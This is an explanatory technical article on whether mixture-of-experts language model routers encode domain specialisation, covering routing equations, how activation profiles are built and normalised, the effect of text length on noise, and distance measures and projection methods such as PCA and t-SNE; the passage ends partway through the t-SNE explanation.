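# Testing whether mixture-of-experts routers encode domain specialisation by clustering expert activation profiles

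## How routing works and what domain specialisation could mean

A mixture-of-experts language model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in each layer and runs only a few of them on any given piece of text. This design has become the usual way to build very large language models because it lets developers add parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without a proportional increase in the arithmetic for each word. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a small open model that has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them at a time.

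The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are sub-networks that acquire whatever roles they have during training, as ElKady, Radwan and Raza (2026) explain in *Mixture-of-Experts*, a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto. Despite their name, they are not designed to handle particular subjects such as law, medicine or computer code. Training might still lead them to specialise by subject. One way to test this is to count how often a trained model uses each expert on each text, then check whether texts on the same subject have similar counts.

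### One token through one layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer updates. Within a layer, attention first mixes information from other tokens into each hidden state, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with E of them, usually of identical shape, and adds a router, a small learned map that selects which ones run.

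Write $h$ for the hidden state of one token and $W$ for the router's matrix, which has one row per expert. The router computes a score for every expert:

$$s = Wh$$

The score $s_i$ is high when $h$ points in the direction of row $i$. A softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{s_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the set $S$ of the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. If $F_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, the output of the layer is the weighted sum

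$$y = \sum_{i \in S} p_i \, F_i(h)$$

and the model adds $y$ to the token's running representation before the next layer begins.

In a toy layer with four experts and k = 2, the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$ and the rows of $W$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The scores are then 2, 1, 3 and −2, and the softmax gives 0.24, 0.09, 0.66 and 0.004. The router selects experts 3 and 1, which have the highest scores, and the layer does not run experts 2 and 4 on this token. If expert 3 returns (1, 0) and expert 1 returns (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.66 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 2), or about (0.66, 0.49).

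Many models rescale the two selected experts' weights to sum to one, which here gives 0.73 and 0.27. The original sparse layer, introduced in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini et al., 2017), also produces weights that sum to one, but it does so by selecting the experts first and then applying the softmax. Rescaling changes how strongly each selected expert contributes but not which experts the router picks, so it doesn't affect a count of selections. The original layer also adds random noise to the scores before selecting, which can change the picks.

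*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) notes that most recent sparse models fit this scheme but differ in the function that turns scores into weights and in the ratio of k to E. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists 128 experts per layer for Qwen3-235B and 384 for Kimi K2, both with k = 8. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), the later Kimi K3 selects 16 of 896 experts, and its router maps a hidden state of 7,168 numbers to one score per expert.

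The router selects experts separately for each token at each layer. Tokens in the same sentence can go to different experts, as can the same word in different contexts. OLMoE has 16 layers and selects 8 of 64 experts in each, so each token produces 128 selections.

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, proposed them as a place for knowledge that all texts need, so that the routed experts would not each have to store a copy of it. With shared experts $G_j$, the layer's output becomes

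$$y = \sum_{j} G_j(h) + \sum_{i \in S} p_i \, F_i(h)$$

Kimi K3 has two shared experts per layer, while Qwen3-235B and OLMoE have none. A shared expert runs on every token, so its activation count cannot distinguish one text from another.

Load balancing is the training pressure that spreads tokens over the routed experts. Without it, Shazeer and colleagues observed, routers tend to settle on the same few experts: the favoured ones train faster, which makes the router favour them more. A common remedy adds a penalty to the training objective,

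$$L = E \sum_{i=1}^{E} a_i \, \bar{p}_i$$

where $a_i$ is the fraction of a batch's tokens that go to expert $i$ and $\bar{p}_i$ is that expert's average softmax probability over the batch. With k = 1 the penalty equals 1 when the load is perfectly even and E when every token goes to one expert with certainty. DeepSeek-V3 mostly balances in another way, which *Affinity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes: each expert has a bias that goes down when the expert is overloaded and up otherwise. The bias affects selection and leaves the output weights alone.

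The penalty above applies to expert use across a batch, so a router can keep it low and still use the experts very unevenly on a legal contract, provided that other texts in the batch offset the imbalance. However, the penalty sends some tokens to experts that suit them less well, which may weaken specialisation.

Some layers have no learned router. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed hash function assigns experts using only the token's vocabulary ID (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The word "cell" therefore goes to the same experts in these layers whether the text is about biology or prisons.

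### Three claims that share a name

Researchers use "specialisation" to mean several things. Dai and colleagues mean that each expert acquires "non-overlapping and focused knowledge", which concerns what the expert's parameters contain. Muennighoff and colleagues define domain specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that go to a given expert, which concerns routing. An expert could be specialised by one definition but not the other, so it helps to separate the possible claims.

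A domain here is a kind of text, identified by a label that researchers choose. Muennighoff and colleagues label text by its source, such as GitHub or arXiv. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, sorts prompts into code, mathematics, stories and factual questions, which are closer to tasks than to subjects. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that what counts as a domain for a language model is an open question. Every claim below is therefore relative to a particular set of labels.

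**Domain information in routing.** The weakest claim is that how often a model uses each expert on a text predicts the text's domain better than chance. This means that the mutual information between expert counts and domain labels is above zero. Evidence for the claim would be a classifier that predicts the domains of new texts from their expert counts, or a finding that two legal texts have more similar counts than a legal text and a medical one. Evidence against it would be a well-powered classifier that performs at chance, or legal and medical texts whose counts differ no more than those of two random batches of legal texts.

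Failing to recover domains by clustering is weaker evidence against this claim than failing to predict them with a classifier. Clustering algorithms don't use domain labels and tend to group texts by whatever varies most, which might be language or formatting. Domain could still account for a smaller part of the variation, which a classifier trained on the labels would detect.

**Domain-dedicated experts.** The next claim is that at least some individual experts receive most of their tokens from one coherent domain. To test it, one runs the model on a corpus with a known mix of domains and counts how many of each expert's tokens came from each domain. The mix affects the result, because if nine tenths of the corpus is law, nearly every expert will look like a law expert.

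An expert can receive a disproportionate share of a domain's tokens while mostly processing other text. Suppose an expert handles 40% of all legal tokens, when even routing would give it 12.5%. If law makes up a tenth of the corpus and the expert receives 12.5% of all tokens, law accounts for only 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.125, or 32%, of what the expert processes. *OLMoE* measures the share of a domain's tokens that go to an expert, but an expert is dedicated to a domain only if that domain makes up a high share of the expert's own tokens. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) also distinguishes between an expert that takes part in a domain and one that does nothing else.

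An expert would count against the claim of domain specialisation if its tokens came from all domains in roughly the proportions of the corpus, or from several unrelated domains. Lasy and colleagues propose the second pattern as a general rival hypothesis, superposed specialisation, in which each expert handles a collection of unrelated fine-grained features.

**Functional specialisation.** The last claim is that an expert's output has some specific effect that the outputs of other experts do not have. Selection counts cannot establish this, because they record only which tokens an expert receives. Herbst and colleagues stress that being selected gives an expert only the opportunity to act. Its output may be close to zero, so they measure its contribution on a token by the length of the vector it adds, $p_i \lVert F_i(h) \rVert$.

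Length alone shows that an expert does something, but not what. Interventions would give better evidence. If switching off one expert damages the model's handling of drug names and little else, while switching off another that receives as many tokens does not, the first has a function of its own. If replacing an expert's output with a neighbour's leaves the model's predictions unchanged, that expert has no function of its own, however selectively the router sends it tokens.

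### Why evidence for one claim does not carry over

Routing can carry a lot of information about domains even when no expert specialises in a single domain. For example, a layer might have four experts, send each token to one of them, and receive equal numbers of tokens from four domains. The table shows the percentage of each domain's tokens sent to each expert.

| Domain | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
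|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Medicine | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Code | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Fiction | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Every column adds up to 100, so the load is perfectly balanced, and no more than 30% of any expert's tokens come from one domain. Yet a text of 1,000 tokens is enough to tell the four rows apart. If tokens were independent draws, the measured percentages would typically miss the true ones by about 1.4 points, while the gaps between rows are ten points. Tokens in real texts are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but a real model has hundreds or thousands of such percentages to compare instead of four.

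The hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an even simpler example, because a hash function assigns the vocabulary to experts more or less arbitrarily, without regard to subject. Legal and medical texts contain different words, so the counts for each expert will generally still differ by domain.

An expert that receives tokens from only one domain need not compute anything specific to that domain. Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model by "sparse upcycling", which Muennighoff and colleagues describe as copying the feed-forward network of an ordinary trained model into every expert, adding a new router, and continuing training so that the copies can diverge. If, right after the copying, a router sent all legal tokens to expert 1 and all other tokens to the other experts, expert 1 would receive only legal tokens but compute exactly the same function as the others. Swapping it with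 any of them would leave the model's output unchanged. Further training would normally make the copies diverge, but measuring how far requires comparing their outputs.

An expert can also have a specific function without specialising in a domain. For example, an expert that promotes closing brackets in code, mathematics and legal citations would receive tokens from all three. The only valid inference here is from dedicated experts to domain information. If an expert draws most of its tokens from law in a corpus where law is a minority, legal texts must on average use that expert more than other texts do.

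### What a clustering test takes in and gives out

Routing appeals to researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, largely because routing data is easy to obtain and store. For each token and layer in Kimi K3, recording the routing means storing 16 expert indices, compared with 7,168 values for the hidden state. Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for finding concepts in hidden states, are additional models that researchers have to train for every layer they want to examine. The router's choices are already computed on every run, so researchers can record them without training another model.

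If the router's choices were also readable, they would show which parts of a model are at work on a given input. Avinash suggests that they could reveal whether a model uses different computational pathways for different tasks, and that unusual routing might warn of drift or of experts falling out of use. Domain information in the routing is enough for a monitor that flags a change in the kind of text a model is processing. Removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by deleting "the experts for it" also requires that those experts do something specific to that subject and that deleting them not destroy much else. Avinash makes only the narrower claim that routing carries domain information, and expressly does not claim that individual experts correspond to clean, interpretable skills.

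A clustering test requires a trained model whose router selections are visible and a collection of texts with domain labels. The researcher runs each text through the model, counts how often the router selects each expert in each layer, and divides by the number of tokens. The result is the text's activation profile (some papers use "routing signature" for a closely related quantity). For OLMoE it has 16 × 64 = 1,024 entries, so Avinash's 80 prompts make a table of 80 rows and 1,024 columns. A projection method can compress the table to two or three dimensions for plotting, and a clustering algorithm groups the rows without using the labels. The researcher then scores how closely the groups match the domain labels. The groups and the score both describe texts, so they bear directly on the first claim, but they don't identify a law expert or measure what any expert computes.

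## Recording expert use and normalising it by sequence length

An activation profile starts as a count of how often the router selects each expert. The researcher must choose which tokens to count and what to divide the counts by. Both choices can create or hide similarity between texts before clustering begins.

### From a text to a table of counts

A text's domain label often reflects more than its subject. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran six open models on nine groups of 128 documents, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, code and Chinese text. All but code came in two formats, one for free generation and one for multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice group for mathematics includes science questions, and the Chinese groups differ from the others in language, content and source. If a cluster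 of profiles matched one of these labels, subject would be only one possible explanation. It therefore helps to record each text's language, format and source alongside its label.

To record the routing, the researcher attaches a forward hook to each router. This is a short function that runs whenever the router does and can copy its output without changing it. The hook should save the indices of the experts that the model selected. Recomputing them from the router's raw scores can identify the wrong experts in models like DeepSeek-V3, where a balancing bias also affects selection. The model should be in evaluation mode, which turns off any random noise that the router adds during training. The table should include only routed experts. Zhou and colleagues, who also used hooks, left shared experts running but excluded them from the analysis.

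Write $S_{\ell,t}$ for the set of experts that layer $\ell$ selects for token $t$, in a text of $T$ tokens. The count for expert $e$ in that layer is

$$A_{\ell,e} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[e \in S_{\ell,t}]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the layer selected the expert for that token and 0 otherwise. The table $A$ has one row per layer and one column per expert. Dividing every entry by the number of tokens gives

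$$x_{\ell,e} = \frac{A_{\ell,e}}{T}$$

and placing the rows end to end gives the activation profile. An OLMoE profile has 1,024 numbers whether the text has 30 tokens or 3,000.

Each layer's row should stay separate because expert numbers are arbitrary, so expert 5 in one layer has no special connection to expert 5 in the next. *TAG-MoE* (2026) averages routing scores over layers as well as tokens, which gives a compact vector with one number per expert position but can erase real differences that a clustering test should detect. For example, in a model with two layers of two experts each, one text might use the experts in proportions (0.8, 0.2) in the first layer and (0.2, 0.8) in the second. A text that does the reverse has the same average, (0.5, 0.5).

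The row sums of $A$ provide a simple check on the recording, because each must equal $kT$ if every token gets $k$ experts. For a 500-token text in OLMoE, that is 4,000. A larger total often means that the hook counted padding, the filler tokens that make all texts in a batch equally long. It can also mean that the model generated text without a cache, so it reprocessed the whole sequence for each new token and the hook counted the early tokens many times.

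### Dividing by length

The following example has one layer with four experts and k = 2.

| Text | Tokens | Counts | Counts divided by T | Counts divided by layer total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| B | 40 | 32, 24, 16, 8 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| C | 10 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |

Texts A and B use the experts in the same proportions, while C reverses them. Yet the straight-line distance between the raw counts of A and B is

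$$\sqrt{24^2 + 18^2 + 12^2 + 6^2} \approx 32.9$$

and the distance between A and C is only 8.9. An algorithm that groups nearby points would put A with C, because they have the same length. After division by T, A and B coincide, and the distance between A and C is 0.89.

Cosine similarity doesn't need this correction because it depends only on the directions of two vectors, not their magnitudes. It is 1 for A and B and 0.67 for A and C, before and after the division. The division matters for methods that use distances or variances, which include most common clustering and projection methods.

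Each entry of the divided profile is the fraction of the text's tokens that used a given expert. The entries for one layer add up to k, and perfectly even use gives k/E for every expert, or 0.125 in OLMoE. Many researchers divide by the layer's total count instead. Avinash does this, and Wang and colleagues do the same thing in another notation when they divide by T × k. The entries then add up to 1, and even use gives 1/E, or about 0.016 in OLMoE. When every token gets k experts, the two versions differ only by the constant factor k:

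$$\frac{A_{\ell,e}}{\sum_{j} A_{\ell,j}} = \frac{A_{\ell,e}}{kT} = \frac{x_{\ell,e}}{k}$$

Within one model, this factor does not affect cosine similarities or the grouping of texts. It matters for comparisons with an even-use baseline, and published formulas do not always treat it consistently. Avinash gives k/E as the value under even use, although dividing by the layer total makes it 1/E. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert specialisation, divides the layer share by k/E, where its formula writes the number of experts as T. Even use therefore comes out at 1/k, whereas dividing by 1/E would have given 1. *DBES* rescales each row to sum to 1 before computing its specialisation scores, which removes the extra factor.

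The two normalisations give different results when tokens receive different numbers of experts. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such design, expert choice, in which each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so some tokens may get several experts and others few. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) also studies models whose computation varies by token. In those models, function words and punctuation activated few experts, and variable names and keywords in code activated more than boilerplate did.

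In a model of this kind, a 10-token text D might have the counts (4, 3, 2, 1). Dividing by the layer total makes D identical to A. Dividing by T gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), half of A's profile, which shows that D received half as much expert computation per token. That difference may itself carry information about the domain, since code and dialogue contain different shares of punctuation and function words. A researcher should divide by the total to compare only the relative use of experts, and by T to compare the amount of computation as well.

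Dropped tokens cause a similar divergence. Some implementations cap the number of tokens an expert can process at once and skip the excess. A count taken at the router then measures the router's preferences but overstates the computation the experts performed. For this kind of analysis, *Expert Threshold Routing* includes plots of usage before capping.

Caps and expert choice also make a text's profile depend on the other tokens in the batch, because all the tokens compete for the same places. In *Expert Threshold Routing*'s expert-choice models, domain preferences looked diffuse and noisy when experts chose from a pool of about 2,000 tokens, and were sharpest with a pool of 512,000. Profiles from such models are comparable only if the batches have the same size and a similar mix of texts.

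### Short texts have noisier profiles

Dividing by T puts long and short texts on the same scale, but it doesn't make their profiles equally precise. A fraction measured on 32 tokens is much noisier than one measured on 2,000, and this noise makes two texts look different even if the router treats them alike.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for one layer under simple assumptions. Suppose two texts of T tokens have identical routing probabilities, every token is an independent draw, and each expert has the same probability $q = k/E$ of being among the k selected. Each entry of a profile then has mean $q$ and variance $q(1-q)/T$. The expected dot product of the two profiles is $Eq^2$, because their errors are independent and cancel on average. The expected squared length of each profile is larger, because a profile's errors do not cancel with themselves:

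$$E\left(q^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{T}\right)$$

Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths, so its expected value is approximately

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2 + q(1-q)/T} = \frac{1}{1 + (E/k - 1)/T}$$

For 64 experts and k = 8, the expected similarity is 1/(1 + 7/T), which is 0.82 at 32 tokens, 0.90 at 64 and 0.97 at 256. The formula is exact at T = 1, where it gives 1/8, because two tokens that each pick 8 of 64 experts at random share one of their eight experts on average.

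Using all 16 layers makes the result vary less from one pair of texts to the next, but it does not raise the expected value, because each layer adds noise in the same proportion as signal.

The ratio E/k determines how much text a model needs. The table applies the formula to five of the models that Zhou and colleagues studied.

| Model | Layers × experts | k | Numbers per profile | Expected cosine at 32 tokens | Tokens needed for 0.95 |
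|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 × 64 | 8 | 1,024 | 0.82 | 133 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 24 × 60 | 4 | 1,440 | 0.70 | 266 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 46 × 64 | 4 | 2,944 | 0.68 | 285 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 × 128 | 8 | 6,144 | 0.68 | 285 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 × 256 | 8 | 10,240 | 0.51 | 589 |

Kimi K3, which selects 16 of 896 experts, would need 1,045 tokens. A text that is long enough for OLMoE can therefore be far too short for a newer, sparser model, and a lower similarity score in the newer model may reflect only noise.

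Real texts violate the assumptions in both directions. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, as *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports that consecutive tokens often go to the same experts. If tokens came in pairs that always shared their experts, a 32-token text would contain 16 independent draws, and the expected similarity in OLMoE would fall from 0.82 to 0.70.

Uneven routing has the opposite effect. If each expert $e$ has its own selection probability $q_e$, the term $E/k$ in the formula becomes $k / \sum_e q_e^2$, which is smaller when the load is uneven. For example, if the router used only 16 of the 64 experts, each on half of the tokens, the expected similarity at 32 tokens would be 0.97. The formula is therefore a rough guide to how much text is enough and should not be used to correct measured similarities. A more direct check is to split each text into alternating blocks of tokens,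 then compare a profile built from the odd blocks with one built from the even blocks. The similarity between the two is roughly the highest score possible at that length.

Noise becomes a serious problem when text length is correlated with the domain label. Suppose a corpus contains legal contracts of 2,000 tokens and trivia questions of 32, and the router treats them identically. Under the assumptions above, the expected similarity in OLMoE would be more than 0.99 between two contracts but only 0.82 between two questions. The expected squared distance between two texts in one layer is 14/T, which is 0.007 for the contracts and 0.44 for the questions. In a plot, the contracts would be tightly grouped in the middle of widely scattered questions. These groups would match the labels fairly well, even though the router did not distinguish law from trivia.

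Layer-normalised cosine similarity removes the effect of prompt length on the scale of expert counts, but profiles from shorter prompts are still noisier. Avinash's description of the measure as robust to differences in prompt length is therefore true only of scale. Avinash recognises that random balanced routing alone produces moderately similar profiles, and compares the measured similarities with a simulation of it. Such a simulation accounts for length only if each simulated text has as many tokens as the real one.

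The simplest remedy is to cut all texts into windows of equal length, say 512 tokens, and discard the remainder. Truncating texts at a maximum length, as Zhou and colleagues do at 2,048 tokens, shortens the longest ones but leaves the rest at different lengths. Windows should come from the same part of each document where possible, because tokens near the start have less context before them. Windows from the same contract share an author and a vocabulary, so they aren't independent examples of legal text.

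Model families split text differently, so the same passage can yield different numbers of tokens in different models. A researcher comparing models therefore has to choose between using the same passages and using equal token counts. Using the same passages keeps the content fixed, which is usually more important, but the noise level should then be estimated separately for each model.

Short questions can't fill a 512-token window. One option is to add up the expert-use counts of several questions with the same label and divide by their combined length. This gives a usable profile of the group but leaves fewer profiles to cluster.

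### Hard counts and their alternatives

Hard counts weight all selected experts equally. In the toy layer of the previous section, a token with router scores 2, 1, 3 and −2 went to experts 3 and 1. Different summaries record this token as follows.

| Summary | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard count | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Softmax weight, all experts | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.004 |
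| Softmax weight, selected experts rescaled | 0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

Averaging softmax weights over a text preserves information about how highly the router scored each expert. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) uses the average routing weight for this reason, arguing that it is more informative than activation frequency for ranking experts. Weights also change smoothly with the hidden state. If two experts have nearly equal scores around the cutoff, a tiny change in the hidden state can swap them, which moves one count from one expert to the other but barely changes their weights.

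However, weights are harder to compare across models than hard counts. A hard count means the same thing in every top-k model, but routers turn scores into weights in different ways. A weight averaged over all experts also includes experts that never ran.

The choice between hard counts and summed routing weights often makes little difference, but not always. Zhou and colleagues scored how over-represented a domain's most important neurons (the individual units inside an expert) were in each expert. They then correlated this score with how much more the router used the expert for that domain than for the others. In five of the six models, the median correlation changed by less than 0.03 when they measured use by summed weights instead of hard counts. In Qwen1.5-MoE it rose from 0.37 to 0.66. The neuron scores include routing weights, which favours the summed-weight measure, but this was true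 of all six models and does not explain why only one stood out. Computing both kinds of profile takes little extra work, and a clustering result that appears with only one of them needs an explanation.

A binary profile records only whether a text used each expert. This works poorly for all but very short texts. If routing is even and tokens are independent, the chance that an OLMoE expert goes unused in a text of $T$ tokens is $(7/8)^T$, which is 1.4% at 32 tokens and 0.02% at 64. The profiles of longer texts therefore consist almost entirely of ones, and dividing them by sequence length cannot recover the proportion of tokens routed to each expert.

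Wang and colleagues use a better set-based measure alongside the frequency profile. For each text, they take the smallest set of experts that accounts for a chosen share of the selections, such as 80%. They then compare two sets by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts in both divided by the number in either. In the example above, at 80%, experts 1, 2 and 3 make up the set for text A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 make up the set for text C. The sets have two experts in common out of four in total, so their similarity is 0.5.

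The measure is easy to interpret, but its chance level is high when experts are used nearly evenly. Reaching 80% would then take about 52 of 64 experts, and two random sets of 52 have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.68. Noise can also change the ranking of experts near the cutoff, so equal-length windows are just as necessary here.

Another option is to keep only the last token's routing weights, since attention lets that token draw on everything before it. In *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, Li and Zhou (2024) concatenated softmax weights across layers and tested whether they could predict how similar people judge two sentences to be. With DeepSeekMoE-16B, the last token's weights reached an average rank correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings on five datasets, compared with 0.46 for weights averaged over all tokens. Li and Zhou conclude that averaging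 over tokens introduces noise.

This result does not carry over easily to a test of domain. In that comparison, each sentence was placed in a prompt that asked for its meaning in one word, so the last token came where the model had to summarise it. Without the prompt, the last token's weights scored only 0.41 on average on the same datasets. In an ordinary passage, the last token may be a full stop, and its routing may depend more on the next word than on the passage's subject. Rating sentence pairs is also a finer task than telling law from medicine, for which the vocabulary of the whole text is useful. With hard counts, a single token also provides only k selections per layer, and the noise formula gives an expected similarity of 1/8 in OLMoE.

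For a first test, hard counts over all tokens in equal-length windows are the most sensible choice. Their chance level is known, and they can be summed across texts later to find what share of an expert's tokens came from each domain, as long as the raw counts and T are stored with the profiles.

### Prompts, generated text and chat templates

A model's routers are active both when it processes an existing text and when it generates a new one. Processing existing texts is the natural choice for testing whether texts from the same domain have similar profiles, because the researcher controls the text, one pass through the model is enough, and the domain label applies to exactly the tokens that the routers process.

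Generated text is suited to studying what a model does when it performs a task. *DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) records routing while a model generates up to 1,024 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token to remove random variation between runs. However, the domain label describes the prompt, and the generated text may not stay on that subject. Answer length also varies by domain, since a model may stop after one sentence on a factual question but continue to the limit on a story. Counting the same number of generated tokens for every prompt avoids this problem. When two models are compared, they also generate different words, so having both process the same answer separates differences in routing from differences in wording.

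Wang and colleagues found that routing on a prompt can be a poor guide to routing on the answer, so the two need separate tables, each divided by its own number of tokens. If they are pooled, the answer's share of the profile depends on the prompt's length. With 32 generated tokens, the answer would make up 62% of the profile for a 20-token question but less than 2% for a 2,000-token contract. Avinash's traces mark each token as prompt or generated, so the two can be separated afterwards. The answer's token count also needs a small correction, because the model never processes the last token it writes and a 32-token answer therefore has routing data for only 31 tokens.

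Chat software wraps each message in a template that marks who is speaking and often includes standing instructions. The template tokens are the same for every text, so counting them makes all profiles more alike. Suppose the template adds 10 tokens to each of texts A and C, and every added token goes to both expert 1 and expert 2. The counts become (18, 16, 4, 2) and (12, 14, 6, 8), and the cosine similarity rises from 0.67 to 0.93. The effect is largest for short texts. A 20-token template makes up half of the input for a 20-token question, but only 4% for a 500-token passage.

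Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by running raw text without a chat template or special tokens. This is the cleanest option for studying how the routers respond to texts, although chat models rarely receive such input in use. The alternative is to include the template but leave its tokens out of both the counts and T. The template can still affect the results, because attention carries information from it into the hidden states of later tokens. Running a sample of texts with and without the template shows whether this matters for a given model.

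The first token should be treated the same way, even in raw text. Models often give it an extreme hidden state whatever the token is, and Wang and colleagues found that this token accounts for the outliers in their comparisons of hidden states and router scores. If it always goes to the same eight experts in a layer, it adds 1/32, or about 0.03, to each of their entries in a 32-token profile, where even use would give 0.125. In a 512-token window it adds only 0.002. Starting the count at the second token removes this contribution and loses only one token of data per sequence.

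## Projecting, clustering and scoring the profiles

Once the activation profiles are in a matrix with one row per text, a researcher has to choose a distance measure, a projection method, a clustering algorithm and a score, each from several reasonable options. A researcher who tries twenty combinations and reports the one that best matches the labels has, in effect, used the labels to choose the clusters. The best approach is therefore to fix one main analysis in advance and treat the others as checks on it.

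### Measuring distance between profiles

Avinash compares two profiles by computing their cosine similarity in each layer and averaging over the L layers:

$$\text{sim}(x, y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos(x_\ell, y_\ell)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the part of profile $x$ for layer $\ell$. Every layer gets the same weight, whereas Euclidean distance between complete profiles gives more weight to the layers in which expert use varies most.

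Most clustering software uses Euclidean distance, but it can reproduce Avinash's measure if the profiles are rescaled first. Dividing each layer's part of the profile by its own length (the square root of its sum of squares) makes the squared Euclidean distance between two profiles equal to $2L(1 - \text{sim})$, so texts that are close by one measure are also close by the other.

Jensen–Shannon divergence treats each layer's counts, divided by their total, as a probability distribution over experts. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

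$$JS(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for texts that share no experts. For texts A and C in the previous section, with shares (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), it is 0.15.

Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive than Euclidean distance to rarely used experts. If one text never uses an expert and another gives it 2% of its selections, that expert adds 0.01 to the divergence. A difference between 20% and 22% adds only 0.0003, although both differences count equally towards Euclidean distance. The extra sensitivity helps if rare experts respond to particular domains, but in a short text 2% may be only a handful of tokens. A similar choice arises in single-cell genomics, which compares cells by their counts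 of active genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) reports that the sum of absolute differences performs about as well as Jensen–Shannon divergence in that field.

Standardising the columns gives rare experts even more weight. It subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so every expert has the same variance across texts. Suppose a busy expert handles 12% of tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between texts, while a rare one is selected an average of 0.5 times per 512-token text. If the rare expert's counts vary only by chance, their standard deviation is about 0.7, so a text that uses it twice is 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. A text would have to send about 65 more tokens than average to the busy expert to be as far above that expert's mean.

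Leaving profile entries unstandardised is the better default for clustering. The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends a common scale for features that are essentially independent, but profile entries already share a unit, the fraction of tokens, and are not independent because they must add up to k within a layer. Taking the square root of every entry is a milder alternative to standardising. It makes the counting noise roughly equal for rarely and frequently used experts, and inflates the rarely used ones less than standardising does.

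Clustering each layer separately can also show where in the model domain information is strongest, but a model with 48 layers then gives 48 chances to find a good match by luck. The main analysis should use all layers together, or one layer chosen using different texts.

### How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP draw a picture

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the profiles vary most. It subtracts the mean profile from every row, computes how each pair of columns varies together (the covariance matrix), and orders that matrix's eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* explains that the first component has the largest possible variance, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variance as it can. Plotting the texts along the first two components gives a two-dimensional picture. Eighty texts yield at most 79 components,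 however many columns the matrix has.

Each PCA component is a weighted sum of expert activations, so a researcher can look up which experts have the largest weights. Distances in a PCA plot are never larger than the distances between the full profiles, so texts that are far apart in the plot have different profiles. Texts that overlap may still differ along components that the plot omits, so the caption should give the share of the total variance that the two plotted components explain.

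t-SNE tries to keep each text's nearest neighbours close instead. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning the distances $d_{ij}$ between profiles into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{m \neq i} \exp(-d_{im}^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The algorithm adjusts the width $\sigma_i$ for each text until the text has a chosen effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which is typically between 5 and 50. For each pair of texts, it then averages the probabilities in the two directions and divides by the number of texts to get $p_{ij}$.

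Next, t-SNE scatters the texts at random in the plane and computes a similar quantity from their distances $r_{ij}$ there:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + r_{ij}^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{m \neq l} (1 + r_{ml}^2)^{-1}}$$

It moves the points step by step to reduce the mismatch $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. This mismatch increases a lot when neighbours end up far apart, but only a little when unrelated texts end up close together.

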